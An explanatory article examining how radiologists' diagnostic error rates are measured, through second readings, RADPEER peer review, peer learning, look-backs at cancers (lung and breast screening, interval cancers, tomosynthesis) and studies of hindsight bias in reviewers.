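Researchers can get different discrepancy rates from the same set of reports, depending on which differences they count. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, reviewed 993 CT and MRI scans from three weeks of night shifts in Nottingham. Trainees wrote provisional reports overnight, and consultants checked them in the morning. The consultants found some discrepancy in 14.5% of the reports. In 5.6%, the discrepancy could have altered the patient's immediate care, and 1.8% had a major discrepancy, meaning a missed critical finding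 that would change treatment and might affect the long-term outcome.

These were trainees' reports, so none of the three rates applies to qualified radiologists. But the definition affects the rate just as much in studies of specialists. Yoon and colleagues (2002) reviewed 512 abdominal and pelvic CTs of injured patients and found discordant readings in 30%, but the second reading changed care in only 2.3%. Gollub and colleagues (1999) found major disagreement in 17% of 143 scans of cancer patients and a change of treatment in 3%. The 22% rate at the children's hospital covers only major disagreements, and including minor ones raises it to 42%.

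Counting only the errors that changed treatment can hide other genuine errors, even though changes in treatment matter most to patients. A missed fracture may not alter the care of a patient who is already going to theatre, and a misread scan may do no harm because a colleague corrects it in time. Dean and colleagues followed up the patients in their discrepant cases for two years and found no documented harm, even from the major discrepancies, which they suggest may be due to the prompt morning review. An audit that counted only harm would therefore have recorded no errors by those trainees.

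The rate also depends on who judges the discrepancies. In the Norwegian abdominal study, gastrointestinal surgeons decided which changes mattered, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?* In Nottingham, a trainee radiologist who had not written any of the reports sorted the discrepancies by severity. A surgeon probably knows better than a radiologist which findings would change an operation, but may give less weight to a small nodule that another doctor would want to follow up.

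### Random checks in England's lung screening

England's lung cancer screening programme invites people aged 55–74 who have ever smoked to an appointment that may lead to a low-dose CT scan. The HLH Imaging Group, a company that reports about 85% of these scans, re-reads a random sample of its negative reports. Babar, Selby and colleagues (2026), all affiliated with HLH, describe the scheme in *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program*, which is therefore a provider's account of its own checks.

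HLH samples 5% of the reports in which the radiologist found nothing that needed action, spreading the sample across sites and reporters. Without this check, no one in the programme would routinely look at those patients' lungs again for 24 months. Another radiologist from the HLH network grades each sampled report as satisfactory, satisfactory with learning points, or unsatisfactory. Cases given either of the last two grades go to a panel of radiologists with at least four years' experience of screening. The panel members don't see the second reader's opinion or one another's before they settle on a grade. If the patient still needs action, HLH informs the screening site.

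The abstract describes this as "blinded double reading", but according to the methods section, the second readers see the original report and its triage category as well as the images. Only the panel is blinded, and only to the opinions of the second reader and the other panel members. The panel reviews only cases that the second reader has questioned, so it can overrule a second reader who was too harsh but can't recover a nodule that the second reader overlooked after reading a colleague's reassuring report. If first reports influence screening radiologists as much as the studies of blinding suggest, the scheme will undercount misses.

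Babar and colleagues chart the agreement rates of 121 reporters but do not state the average. The closest published figure they give is from the Yorkshire Lung Screening Trial, the model for HLH's scheme. Reviewers there also re-read a random 5% of negative scans, and finally judged 1% of that sample unsatisfactory.

A programme could have 99% of its sampled reports graded satisfactory and still miss a substantial share of cancers, because lung cancer is present in only 1–1.5% of screening scans. Suppose a programme performs 100,000 scans, of which 1,000 show a cancer, and its radiologists miss 200 of these, a miss rate of 20%. If the programme issues 80,000 negative reports, the missed cancers account for only 0.25% of them. A 5% sample would contain 4,000 reports and about ten missed cancers, which the second readers would have to spot. The Yorkshire figure can't be converted into a miss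 rate for cancer, because radiologists in that programme also report other findings, and an unsatisfactory report may involve only those.

The sample is also too small to judge individual radiologists. HLH expects each radiologist to write at least 500 screening reports a year. At that minimum, at most 25 would be re-read. If 1% of re-read reports were graded unsatisfactory, the radiologist would receive such a grade about once every four years. HLH therefore monitors individuals mainly by how often they refer patients for further review. If a radiologist exceeds one of the national limits for two quarters in a row, HLH has an expert re-read the last 25 cases of the relevant kind. Even then, if the expert agreed with 80% of the referrals, that figure would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

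The national limits on referrals only catch radiologists who refer too many people. Babar and colleagues propose adding a lower limit to find those who may be missing disease. A minimum of 1% for lung nodules would have flagged one of 136 reporters in 2025–26. A low referral rate might mean that a radiologist misses cancers, or only that she raises fewer false alarms. To find out which, HLH would have to link its reports to later cancer diagnoses, which Babar and colleagues expect to take years.

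## Peer review programs that score disagreements between colleagues

In many American radiology practices, colleagues check and score one another's reports as part of their daily work. The most common system is RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology (ACR) started in the early 2000s. By January 2019 it covered 1,036 practices and 18,000 radiologists, according to Radiology Business, a trade news site, and it has collected more than 41 million reviews. At many sites, reviewers record serious disagreements in fewer than 1% of cases, well below the 3–5% found in large studies of general work. They probably don't record everything they notice, so despite its size, the programme may underestimate how often radiologists make mistakes in ordinary practice.

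### One review, from scan to score

A radiologist reading a follow-up chest CT normally compares it with the patient's earlier scan and reads the report a colleague wrote on that scan. This gives her an opinion about whether the colleague was right. According to ACR's *RADPEER* web page, she can complete a peer review by turning that opinion into a score and submitting it through a secure website. She doesn't have to write a second report.

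She has five scores to choose from. The definitions below paraphrase ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, and the examples come from ACR's *User Guide Admin*.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report | – |
| 2a | An understandable miss, unlikely to matter clinically | A 7 mm lymph node on an abdominal CT |
| 2b | An understandable miss, likely to matter | A subtle lung cancer, visible on a chest CT in retrospect |
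| 3a | A finding radiologists should get right most of the time, unlikely to matter | A 2 cm bone cyst on a knee MRI |
| 3b | A finding radiologists should get right most of the time, likely to matter | A 2 cm breast mass on a chest CT |

Reviewers can score overcalls as well as misses. In one of the guide's examples of a 3b, a radiologist mistook a fold of skin on a newborn's X-ray for a collapsed lung, and the baby was given a chest tube.

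The reviewer has to guess how many other radiologists would have got the case right to choose between a 2 and a 3. The distinction can be fine. In the guide's examples, a small subdural haematoma (a bleed between the brain and the skull) on a brain CT is a 3b, but it is a 2b if it lies around the tentorium, a membrane at the back of the brain.

Goldberg-Stein, Frigini and colleagues (2017) describe the current scale, a 2016 revision, in *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates*. The revision dropped the fourth level, which was for findings that radiologists should almost always get right, and made clinical importance part of the score. Under the older scale, reviewers could record whether a discrepancy mattered clinically, but few did.

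This complicates comparisons between older and newer studies. Researchers using the old scale usually counted scores of 3 and 4 as significant, which excluded a subtle lung cancer scored 2. Those using the new scale may count everything from 2b upwards, which includes the subtle cancer but also every 3a, which by definition is unlikely to matter.

The software holds any score of 2b or higher until the practice's chair or quality committee has reviewed the case, and the committee can change the score before it goes to the College. Scores of 1 and 2a go to the College without this review. As in England's lung screening programme, the committee can therefore correct a reviewer who was too harsh but not one who was too lenient.

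### Colleagues find 0.6%, outsiders 3.5%

Reviewers in programmes that used the RADPEER scale rated between 97.0% and 99.8% of reports as concordant, according to O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013) in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, though elsewhere the paper gives the lower end as 98.5%. This is a generous definition of "concordant", because it includes scores of 2 on the old scale, which a reviewer could give while disagreeing with the report.

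O'Keeffe and colleagues ran their own pilot in outpatient clinics in Edmonton, Canada, in 2009–10. Software on the workstations of ten radiologists picked earlier examinations at random and prompted them to score the reports. The radiologists reviewed 1,705 cases and disagreed with the report in 12. Ten of these disagreements (0.6% of all reviews) had a score of 3 or 4, and a quality committee later judged all ten to be errors. However, O'Keeffe and colleagues also cite a study in which specialists who scored the same set of serious cases agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Davis, one of O'Keeffe's colleagues on the pilot, had developed the software and worked for the company that sold it.

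Reviewers from outside the practice have reported much higher rates. The American Medical Foundation for Peer Review and Education has panels of experienced academic radiologists check other practices' work. Between 2002 and 2008, its panels reviewed more than 12,600 readings by 42 radiologists in five practices, randomly selecting 200 to 300 cases per radiologist. In *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review*, Merritt and Baram-Clothier report significant errors, defined as gross errors or misses of apparent findings, in 3.5% of readings. They say this is up to ten times the RADPEER rate and conclude that external review is more objective.

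The size of the gap depends on which RADPEER figure one uses. Published rates of significant discrepancy on the RADPEER scale range from 0.2% to 3.0%. The external rate is close to the top of that range but about six times Edmonton's 0.6%. The external study is a conference abstract from the foundation that runs the reviews, and the foundation has an interest in showing that outside review finds more. The panels used their own error scale, so their "apparent finding" may not match a RADPEER score of 3.

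The types of examination differed too. The external panels found the fewest errors in ultrasound and plain X-rays and the most in body imaging and neuroradiology, which rely heavily on CT and MRI. The Edmonton pilot included no CT or MRI. Some of the sixfold gap must therefore come from this difference, but the abstract has too little detail to work out how much.

Merritt and Baram-Clothier also found that individual error rates ranged from under 1% to over 7%. Much of this variation could be due to chance rather than skill. If all 42 radiologists had a true error rate of 3.5% and the panel reviewed 250 cases for each, most would have measured error rates between 1% and 6%.

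### Rebuilding the review tool

If reviewers are holding back, changing how they submit reviews might raise the rate of reported disagreements even if the quality of the reports stays the same. At Loyola University Medical Center, near Chicago, three sections with 24 radiologists switched from entering scores on the RADPEER website to using a tool inside the system where they already viewed images. The tool prompted them to review earlier examinations at random and left the original radiologist's name off the report.

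*Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase* (Yacoub, Obara and Bova, 2019) compared the four months before peer review was integrated into PACS with the four months after. The average rate of discrepancies scored 2b or higher rose from 0.19% to 0.93% per radiologist. The reports are unlikely to have become about five times worse in a few months, so most of the increase probably came from the new tool. The standard deviation between radiologists (1.45%) was larger than the average, so a few of them may account for much of the rise.

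Another 14 radiologists kept using the website and reported no significant discrepancies in either period. They are a poor control group. According to Radiology Business' *Integrating peer review into PACS helps boost radiologists’ ability to find discrepancies*, they worked in mammography, interventional radiology and nuclear medicine, while the radiologists who switched worked in body, musculoskeletal and brain imaging. Mammography produces few discrepancies in peer review, partly because most screening mammograms are normal.

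Yacoub and colleagues suggest three reasons for the rise: the new tool took fewer clicks, radiologists could no longer pick easy cases, and they didn't see whose report they were judging. Since all three changes came at once, the study can't separate their effects. Edmonton had already combined random selection with built-in software, and its rate was still only 0.6%. This might mean that hiding the original radiologist's name matters most, but the lack of CT and MRI at Edmonton makes the comparison loose. Even the new rate at Loyola was only about a quarter of what the external panels reported.

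### Sampling at random or looking for mistakes

Jason Itri and colleagues at the University of Virginia compared random review with a system in which radiologists submitted errors they had come across. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* gives the results for ten abdominal radiologists, with a year of each system:

| | Random review | Cases submitted because of an error |
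|---|---|---|
| Cases | Nearly 1,700 | 190 |
| Minor discrepancies | 44 | 60 |
| Significant discrepancies | 0 | 94 |
| Major discrepancies | 0 | 36 |

The 130 significant and major errors came from all the work that radiologists happened to look back on, so they don't prove that the random reviewers overlooked or hid many serious errors. Ten radiologists reading 18,000 examinations a year each, the workload Bruno assumes, would produce 180,000 reports. If those reports contained only the 130 known errors, a random sample of 1,700 would include about one of them, and could easily include none.

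The better evidence of under-reporting is that no significant errors were reported in the random sample. It should have contained about 60 at the external panels' rate of 3.5%, and about ten even at Edmonton's 0.6%. Studies also usually find more disagreement than average in abdominal imaging.

Other departments saw similar jumps when they began asking radiologists to report mistakes. At Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, reported discrepancies rose from 64 in ten months under RADPEER to 488 in ten months under the new system, according to Orenstein's *Peerless Review* (2019). *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* describes another practice, where submissions rose from 3 discrepancies a month to 36 "learning opportunities". But the number of radiologists taking part each month also rose, from 5 to about 35, so most of the twelvefold increase came from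 wider participation. Submissions per participant rose only from 0.6 to about 1.

None of these counts gives an error rate, because a department may know that its radiologists submitted 488 discrepancies but not how many old reports they looked at, or how many errors they saw and didn't submit. The counts give a minimum number of errors, and the discrepancies themselves give radiologists far more to learn from.

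### Why colleagues record so few disagreements

Reviewers can avoid awkward cases. RADPEER assumes that radiologists will score every earlier examination they open, but they often don't when they are busy. O'Keeffe and colleagues think the most complex cases are the most likely to go unscored. At Lahey, a computer picked the cases, but radiologists could close one and move on. Jennifer Broder, who was in charge of quality there, told Orenstein that many did so when a case was hard or contained a mistake.

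Skipped cases alone are unlikely to explain the gap, at least in Edmonton, where the software assigned 2,241 cases and radiologists left 536 unreviewed. For the overall rate to reach 3.5%, about 68 of those 536, or 13%, would have to contain a significant discrepancy. That seems implausibly high for outpatient X-rays and ultrasound scans, especially as some cases went unreviewed only because the old images or reports were unavailable. Selection could have a much larger effect where reviewers choose every case themselves.

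Reviewers also see the first report, which tends to reduce disagreements in any second reading. But the newer scan can make old misses easier to spot. Broder considered this unfair to the first radiologist, and it should raise the disagreement rate. Babiarz and Yousem's neuroradiologists worked under the same conditions and still recorded a rate of 2%, so seeing the first report probably doesn't explain rates as low as 0.19%.

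Some under-reporting comes from politeness. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a children's hospital where researchers read the comments attached to scores of 1 and found that some contained minor criticisms that should have earned a 2. In Edmonton, reviewers gave only two scores of 2 and nine scores of 3, although small disagreements normally far outnumber serious ones. In other programmes, 1.4–3.6% of all reviews received a 2. The most likely explanation is that the Edmonton reviewers also noticed small disagreements but gave the reports a 1 anyway. This is good evidence that radiologists play down minor differences, but it doesn't establish that they conceal serious ones.

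The evidence on serious errors comes mostly from what radiologists say about their own practices. *Forty-One Million RADPEER Reviews Later* (Chaudhry and colleagues, 2020) summarises replies from more than 300 practices to the RADPEER committee's 2018 survey of users. Radiology Business reports that about 31% of respondents said their practice under-reported significant discrepancies, while 44% said it did not. It also reports their concerns about peer review: 56% worried that lawyers would obtain the scores in a malpractice case, 52% worried about being graded by peers, 38% feared harm to a physician's credentials (permission to practise at a hospital), and 35% found it awkward to judge senior colleagues.

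These fears may not depend on what a department does with the scores. Broder said Lahey didn't use them for anything, yet radiologists who received any score other than 1 became extremely anxious about who would see it. Among practices, 38% thought anonymity would improve the reporting of disagreements and 30% thought it would not.

In the survey, the most common reason for not using RADPEER routinely was that it took too much time. A shortage of time explains why practices complete few reviews, but it can also lower the *rate* of discrepancies, because disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. A reviewer can give a 1 and return to her work, whereas a 2b or a 3 sends the case to a committee and may call for an explanation. The only discrepancy score that avoids the committee is 2a, so a hurried or tactful reviewer has a reason to decide that a miss was understandable and didn't matter.

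### Measurement or learning

RADPEER's defenders can reply that a programme meant for learning doesn't need an accurate error rate, as long as radiologists see some of their mistakes and improve. Chaudhry and colleagues write that RADPEER was "explicitly designed to improve quality and facilitate peer learning", and Goldberg-Stein and colleagues call non-punitive learning its central goal.

Haas, Mogel and Attaya write in *Peer learning on a shoe string* (2020) that radiologists conceived peer review as a way to measure and evaluate performance. They quote a 2009 paper that described it as "geared primarily toward measuring diagnostic accuracy". When they wrote, the American College of Radiology's accreditation rules for CT, MRI and some other imaging required random selection of cases, scoring, and performance statistics for each radiologist. In a 2018 survey, 92% of practices said they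 used RADPEER to meet accreditation requirements.

Scored review is also an inefficient way to learn. At significant-discrepancy rates of 0.2–0.8%, a practice has to complete 125 to 500 reviews, on average, to find one. If the defence is right, no one should quote RADPEER's concordance rates as evidence of radiologists' accuracy.

Many departments have moved to "peer learning", which drops the scores. Radiologists submit mistakes and "great calls" (cases where a colleague spotted something difficult) and discuss them at a conference, usually without naming the original reader. David Larson, who developed a model for this at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, told Orenstein that his group could discuss up to 30 cases in an hour. *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* reports that participants at a 2020 meeting sponsored by the College advised departments to keep these activities separate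 from any evaluation of individuals.

Peer learning does not measure how often radiologists miss findings. Haas and colleagues started a monthly video conference for 24 radiologists in California's Central Valley and kept no record of the cases or who had read them. Such a conference can't identify a radiologist who misses far more than the others, so they also kept their existing audit, in which a committee graded an anonymised random 2% of cases. Of the ten radiologists who answered a survey, eight rated the conference above the audit for educational value, though enthusiastic attendees were probably the most likely to reply.

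The American College of Radiology (ACR) approved peer learning in summer 2021 as a second way for practices to meet its quality assurance requirement, according to ACR's *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation*. In *Current State of Peer Learning in Radiology*, Sharpe, Tarrant and colleagues (2023) report that 53% of radiologists surveyed in early 2022 said they used peer learning and 29% said they did not. Only 6% of the 20,850 members contacted replied. The reported margin of error of 2.9 percentage points doesn't account for the possibility that radiologists who used peer learning were more willing to respond.

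The College now plans to combine both approaches in one product, RADPEER QI, which would keep the scored reviews and add tools for tracking learning cases and organising conferences. In July 2026, ACR's *Next-Generation Peer Review with Peer Learning* promised a launch "this summer", while ACR's main RADPEER page lists it as "Coming Soon" with no date. The other new features announced are a simpler interface and a role for a peer learning leader. A simpler interface may reduce the effort of reviewing, but the announced features don't include random selection or hiding the original radiologist's name, the other two changes that Loyola made.

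## Going back to earlier images after a cancer is found

Second readings and peer review usually don't establish which reader was right. Researchers can partly answer that question by starting with patients who now have a proven cancer. They retrieve images that radiologists reported as normal months or years earlier and check whether the tumour was already visible. This method can also reveal tumours that a second reader would have missed too, because most tumours keep growing until someone notices them. Researchers can still disagree about whether the old image showed enough for a radiologist to act on.

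### Lung cancer: 19%, 40% and 90%

In 1981, Forrest and colleagues looked at earlier chest X-rays of patients who had since developed lung cancer. Brady gives their false-negative rate as 40%, where a false negative is a lesion that was visible on the earlier films but absent from the reports.

Two years later, Muhm and colleagues published a much higher figure from the Mayo Lung Project, which screened male smokers with a chest X-ray every four months. In retrospect, 90% of the tumours were visible on earlier films, in one case on a film taken 53 months before. According to *Impossible errors* (Maskell, 2018), the figure refers to 50 peripheral cancers. These lie in the outer parts of the lung, where the heart and large vessels are less likely to hide them.

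The lowest of the three figures, 19%, comes from *Miss rate of lung cancer on the chest radiograph in clinical practice* (Quekel, 1999). A large community hospital in Heerlen, the Netherlands, saw 495 patients with non-small cell lung cancer, the most common kind, between 1992 and 1995. All the chest films were available for 396 of them, and in 259 the tumour appeared as a nodule. Radiologists had missed 49 of these. The missed tumours had a median diameter of 16 mm, compared with 40 mm for the detected ones, and other structures overlapped 71% of the missed tumours and 2% of the detected ones. The median delay was 472 days for missed tumours and 29 days for detected ones. In 21 of the 49 patients, the tumour advanced from stage T1 to the larger or more invasive T2 during the delay.

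Much of the spread from 19% to 90% probably comes from how many earlier films the patients had. Suppose a man's tumour doubles in volume every four months and a radiologist finds it when it is 20 mm across. In the Mayo project, he would have had films taken four months and a year before it was found, when it was about 16 mm and 10 mm across. A reviewer who knows where to look has a good chance of seeing it on at least one of them, which was enough to count as a miss. In Heerlen, a man might have had his first chest X-ray when he started coughing, with a tumour already 40 mm across. With no earlier film on which anyone could have missed it, he would count as a detected case and lower the miss rate.

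The 90% measures how often a tumour left some earlier trace, so it also isn't a miss rate in the usual sense. Maskell argues that some of these cases, perhaps most, were "impossible errors", which a reader could recognise only by knowing where the cancer later appeared.

What counts as a miss can change the miss rate, even within one group of patients. In *Problems in radiographic detection and diagnosis of lung cancer*, Hayabuchi, Russell and colleagues studied 64 patients whose tumours showed up on chest X-rays taken every two years in a long-running Japanese health study. Doctors had failed to diagnose 17 of the tumours when they first appeared on film, a miss rate of 27%. But 11 of the 17 were equivocal and detectable only by looking back through the series of films. Excluding those 11 lowers the rate to 9%.

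The miss rate also depends on the denominator. In a large American screening trial, 70,633 people had screening chest X-rays, and 151 of them apparently developed lung cancer within a year of a negative film. *Interval lung cancers not detected on screening chest X-rays* (Kvale, Johnson and colleagues) reports that reviewers could re-examine 127 of these cases and judged that the cancer was probably present on the film in 45, or 35%. The 35% is a share of the cancers that screening failed to find. Screening had also found 299 lung cancers, so radiologists missed 45 of the about 344 cancers present on the films, or 13%.

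Even 13% is probably too low, because a tumour that a radiologist overlooks at one annual screen and finds at the next counts as a success. *Retrospective review of lung cancers diagnosed in annual rounds of CT screening* (2014) suggests that this is common, at least with CT. Three radiologists reviewed the previous year's scans of 104 people whose cancers were found in repeat rounds of screening. The cancer was visible in 80 of those scans (77%). The first reader had not identified it in 56 of the 80, and in the other 24 had identified an abnormality but not classified it as malignant. Perceptual misses therefore made up 70% of the visible cancers, in the middle of Brady's range of 60–80%.

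All 80 cancers that were visible on the earlier scan were at stage I at that point. By the time of diagnosis, 14 of them (18%) had progressed beyond stage I, compared with 7 of the 24 (29%) that had been invisible. The invisible cancers also grew faster. Slow-growing tumours are likely to make up a larger share of the misses in a look-back than of lung cancers in general, because they can be visible but overlooked on several scans, while a fast-growing tumour may go from invisible to obvious between two scans.

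### Interval cancers in breast screening

Breast screening programmes review old images routinely. An interval cancer is one that emerges after a negative screening mammogram and before the next is due. Programmes that screen every two years mostly see between 8 and 21 of them per 10,000 screens, according to Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*. Reviewers compare the last screening mammogram with the one taken at diagnosis and put each cancer into a category. The definitions vary, but these are the usual ones:

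| Category | Last screening mammogram | Mammogram at diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| True interval | No sign of the cancer | Cancer visible |
| Occult | No sign of the cancer | Still no sign of the cancer |
| Minimal signs | Minor or non-specific finding | Cancer visible |
| Missed (false negative) | Obvious finding | Cancer visible |

In one of the largest reviews, *True and Missed Interval Cancer in Organized Mammographic Screening* (2021), Hovda, Hoff and colleagues classified 1,010 interval cancers from 2004 to 2016 in BreastScreen Norway, the national programme. They judged 246 (24%) to be missed, 285 (28%) to show minimal signs and 479 (47%) to be true or occult. The missed share is within the 20–25% that Houssami and Hunter found typical. However, the Norwegian reviewers knew the diagnosis, and informed reviewers tend to call more cancers missed than blinded ones do.

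Authors who quote such reviews sometimes merge the middle categories into the last one. In *Why we still miss breast cancers*, Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026) write that nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible on earlier images, and call these true perceptual errors. About half of the Norwegian interval cancers showed something on the earlier mammogram, but the finding was obvious in fewer than half of those. The radiologist may also have noticed a visible finding and judged it harmless.

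The share of interval cancers that reviewers call missed is a poor measure of how well radiologists read. Houssami and Hunter summarise a Dutch review of 800 interval cancers, in which reviewers judged that radiologists had missed 31% of those from the first year after screening but only 19% of those from the second. By the second year, more new tumours have had time to appear. If a programme screened women less often, the missed share would probably fall even if radiologists read no better.

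Interval cancers are only some of the cancers that screening misses. A radiologist may also overlook a tumour that a colleague finds at a screen two years later. A companion study, *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, covers 1,225 Norwegian women whose cancers were detected at screening. Reviewers of their previous mammograms classed 22% of the cancers as missed and 32% as minimal signs, almost the same proportions as for interval cancers.

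Screening finds far more cancers than emerge between screens. In older Norwegian figures, interval cancers made up 27% of the cancers in women who had been screened before. Out of 1,000 such cancers, about 270 would be interval cancers, 66 of them missed at the last screen. The other 730 would be found at a screen, about 160 of them after being missed at the previous one. A review of interval cancers alone would therefore leave out roughly 70% of the obvious misses. This estimate is rough, partly because the review behind it took similar numbers of cancers from each centre and so gave small centres too much weight, as *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer* explains.

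### Cancers that tomosynthesis did not detect

Tomosynthesis takes X-rays of the breast from several angles and combines them into thin slices, so that overlapping tissue hides less. In a trial in Malmö, Sweden, 14,848 women had both tomosynthesis and ordinary digital mammography at the same visit, and radiologists read the two separately. They found 129 cancers with tomosynthesis. Johnson, Ikeda and colleagues (2024) reviewed 89 cancers that were not found with tomosynthesis in *Cancers not detected in one-view breast tomosynthesis screening*. Eight of these were found only in the ordinary mammography reading, 22 were interval cancers and 59 were found at the next screening round.

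Reviewers with full access to later images and reports judged 22 of the 89 undetected cancers (25%) to be false negatives, or 1.5 per 1,000 women screened. They judged another 21 to have minimal signs and 46 to be invisible. Although tomosynthesis is more sensitive than ordinary mammography, the share of undetected cancers called false negatives was higher than the 17% on the ordinary mammograms, perhaps because tomosynthesis also shows more to someone looking back.

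The reviewers attributed 16 of the 22 false negatives to misinterpretation and six to not noticing the finding. This is the reverse of the pattern in CT screening for lung cancer. Half of the 22 looked like normal dense tissue.

Of the false negatives, 36% were in women with dense breasts, compared with 61% of the cancers that tomosynthesis detected. Johnson and colleagues think that dense tissue often hides a cancer even from a reviewer who knows it is there. The reviewer then classifies the exam as a true negative, which attributes the missed cancer to the image rather than the reader. The lower percentage therefore doesn't mean that radiologists read dense breasts more accurately.

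Small changes in the categories can alter the result as much as they did for lung cancer. In a Norwegian trial of tomosynthesis, an informed review judged 16.4% of 110 undetected cancers to be false negatives. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the figure rises to 30.9% if "significant" minimal signs are included, a grouping they consider closer to their own definition. A newer Norwegian review, held in August 2025, also separates significant from non-specific minimal signs. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* defines the significant ones as subtle findings that would not necessarily justify calling the woman back.

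### Searching reports for "visible in retrospect"

Radiologists who notice an old miss while reading a new scan sometimes mention it in the new report. In *Analysis of "visible in retrospect" to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports* (2022), Noguchi, Yamashita and colleagues used these remarks to count misses without re-reading any images. They searched 135,251 reports from 34 months at a hospital in Fukuoka, Japan, for terms such as "looking back", "retrospective", "re-reading" and "addendum". They then checked the matching reports, excluded misinterpretations and kept the findings that no earlier report had mentioned.

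They identified 962 such findings, equal to 0.71% of examinations or 1.4 per working day. The rate was 0.87% for CT and 0.57% for MRI. The largest group was 210 localised lung lesions on CT. They also found problems that a study of cancer patients would leave out, including 170 vascular lesions and 83 inflammatory ones.

The 0.71% is probably well below the true rate. Noguchi and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists do not always record the misses they notice, and that doctors are often reluctant to document a colleague's mistake, a problem that also affects RADPEER. Radiologists are also unlikely to find a miss if the patient never returns for another scan. If only half the examinations had an earlier scan for comparison, the rate among those would be about 1.4%.

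The method can still show a department where its misses cluster, and it takes little work once the search is automated. It is less reliable for tracking progress, since a fall in the count could mean either that radiologists are missing less or that they are reporting misses less candidly. Agreed wording would help, and Leonard Berlin recommends a neutral sentence stating that the lesion was present in retrospect on the earlier image, without words such as "missed" or "error".

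### People who never develop cancer

Reviewing the earlier images of cancer patients can't show how many healthy people have the same faint signs. The Mayo Clinic's later CT screening study gives some idea. CancerNetwork's *Lessons Learned From Large Lung Cancer Screening Program* reports that, of 1,026 participants who had a second annual scan, 20% had a nodule that radiologists had missed the year before but could see in retrospect. Most of the nodules were small. *Five year Lung Cancer* reports that 66 of the study's 1,520 participants were diagnosed with lung cancer. If the 20% rate held for all participants, about 300 had an overlooked nodule on the first scan. Even if all 66 cancer patients were among them, nearly four in five of the 300 were not diagnosed with lung cancer during the study.

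The same problem applies to minimal signs on mammograms. At Norway's earlier rate of about 18 interval cancers per 10,000 screens, roughly five of the 18 would have shown minimal signs. If 2% of healthy women had similar signs, radiologists would have to call back about 200 of them to catch those five cancers. Because the Norwegian interval cancer review includes no healthy women, it can't show whether the real figure is 2% or 10%. It also can't count overcalls, so a department could improve its results in such a review simply by calling back more women.

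A look-back also finds only the missed tumours that are later diagnosed. It leaves out those that never grow enough to cause trouble and those in patients who die of something else first. It may leave out patients who move away, unless a cancer registry can link their records. The count is incomplete for recent images, because many of the tumours missed on them have not yet been diagnosed. In Heerlen the median delay was 472 days, so a hospital that checked a year after taking its films would still not know about most of the tumours it had missed.

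## How knowing the outcome changes what reviewers call a miss

Reviewers who look back at a cancer patient's earlier images usually know that the cancer developed, and often where. This exposes them to hindsight bias (also called "creeping determinism", according to Brady), the false belief that they would have foreseen the outcome. People automatically and immediately absorb the outcome into their understanding of earlier events, so a reviewer can't easily look at an old mammogram as if she didn't know about the cancer.

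### How knowledge changes what people see

In a 2004 study of a visual form of the bias, Harley, Carlsen and Loftus showed people blurred photographs of celebrities that slowly became clear, and asked them to say when they recognised each face. People later thought they had recognised the faces at a blurrier stage than they had, and warning them about the bias did not help, according to Schill, Gray and Brady (2023) in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*. In another 2004 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues found that children and adults who knew what a blurred object was overestimated how well their peers would recognise it. A reviewer makes a similar judgement when she decides that a colleague should have seen a tumour.

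In *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception*, Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020) tested 16 radiologists on 15 chest X-rays that each contained one lung nodule. The radiologists first reduced the blur on each image until they could detect the nodule, then increased it until they no longer could. Once they knew where the nodule was, they could still detect it at levels of blur where they had not found it before. The effect was greater for faint nodules, and experience made no significant difference.

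Chen and colleagues then told the radiologists about hindsight bias, asked them to counteract it and repeated the experiment. This time the two measurements did not differ significantly. But the radiologists saw the same images again, so they may have remembered where the nodules were. If so, they had hindsight from the start, which would have narrowed the gap between the two measurements even without a warning. Schill and colleagues add that the radiologists may have adjusted their answers to suit the experimenters.

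Schill and colleagues also point out that people may keep reporting an object as it fades simply because they have just seen it, so they shuffled the images in their own experiment. They showed 34 radiologists abnormal mammograms for three seconds each and asked whether the abnormality was a mass or a calcification (a deposit of calcium). Each mammogram appeared at five levels of visual noise. On the noisiest versions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.60 when the radiologists had already seen the clear image and 0.55 when they had not, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

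The improvement was small, and the radiologists were identifying a type of abnormality rather than deciding whether one was present. Still, it suggests that knowledge can help a radiologist see more in a poor image, as well as make her overconfident about what she would have seen without it. An informed reviewer who points to a faint tumour may well be right that it is there, but she is wrong to assume that someone without her knowledge would have noticed it too.

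### The same mammograms under different reviews

Several studies have measured this effect by comparing different methods of reviewing the same mammograms. In 1993, Harvey and colleagues reviewed the earlier mammograms of women whose cancers were too small to feel and were found on a later mammogram. According to Brady, reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% of cases when they read the earlier mammograms blind, and in 75% when they knew about the later findings.

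*Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) summarises a study in which Moberg and colleagues (1999) tested a smaller change. They took the last screening mammograms of 59 women with interval cancers and mixed them with 416 others, nearly all from women without cancer. Three reviewers looked for the site of each future cancer without seeing the mammograms taken at diagnosis. They correctly picked out 15%, 15% and 12% of the interval cancers. When they reviewed the interval cancers on their own, the figures rose to 27%, 27% and 25%.

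In the mixed review, two of the three reviewers picked almost as many wrong sites as right ones. If Moberg and colleagues had recorded only whether a reviewer found a mammogram suspicious, they would have counted nearly twice as many misses for those two. Some of the correct sites may also have been lucky guesses.

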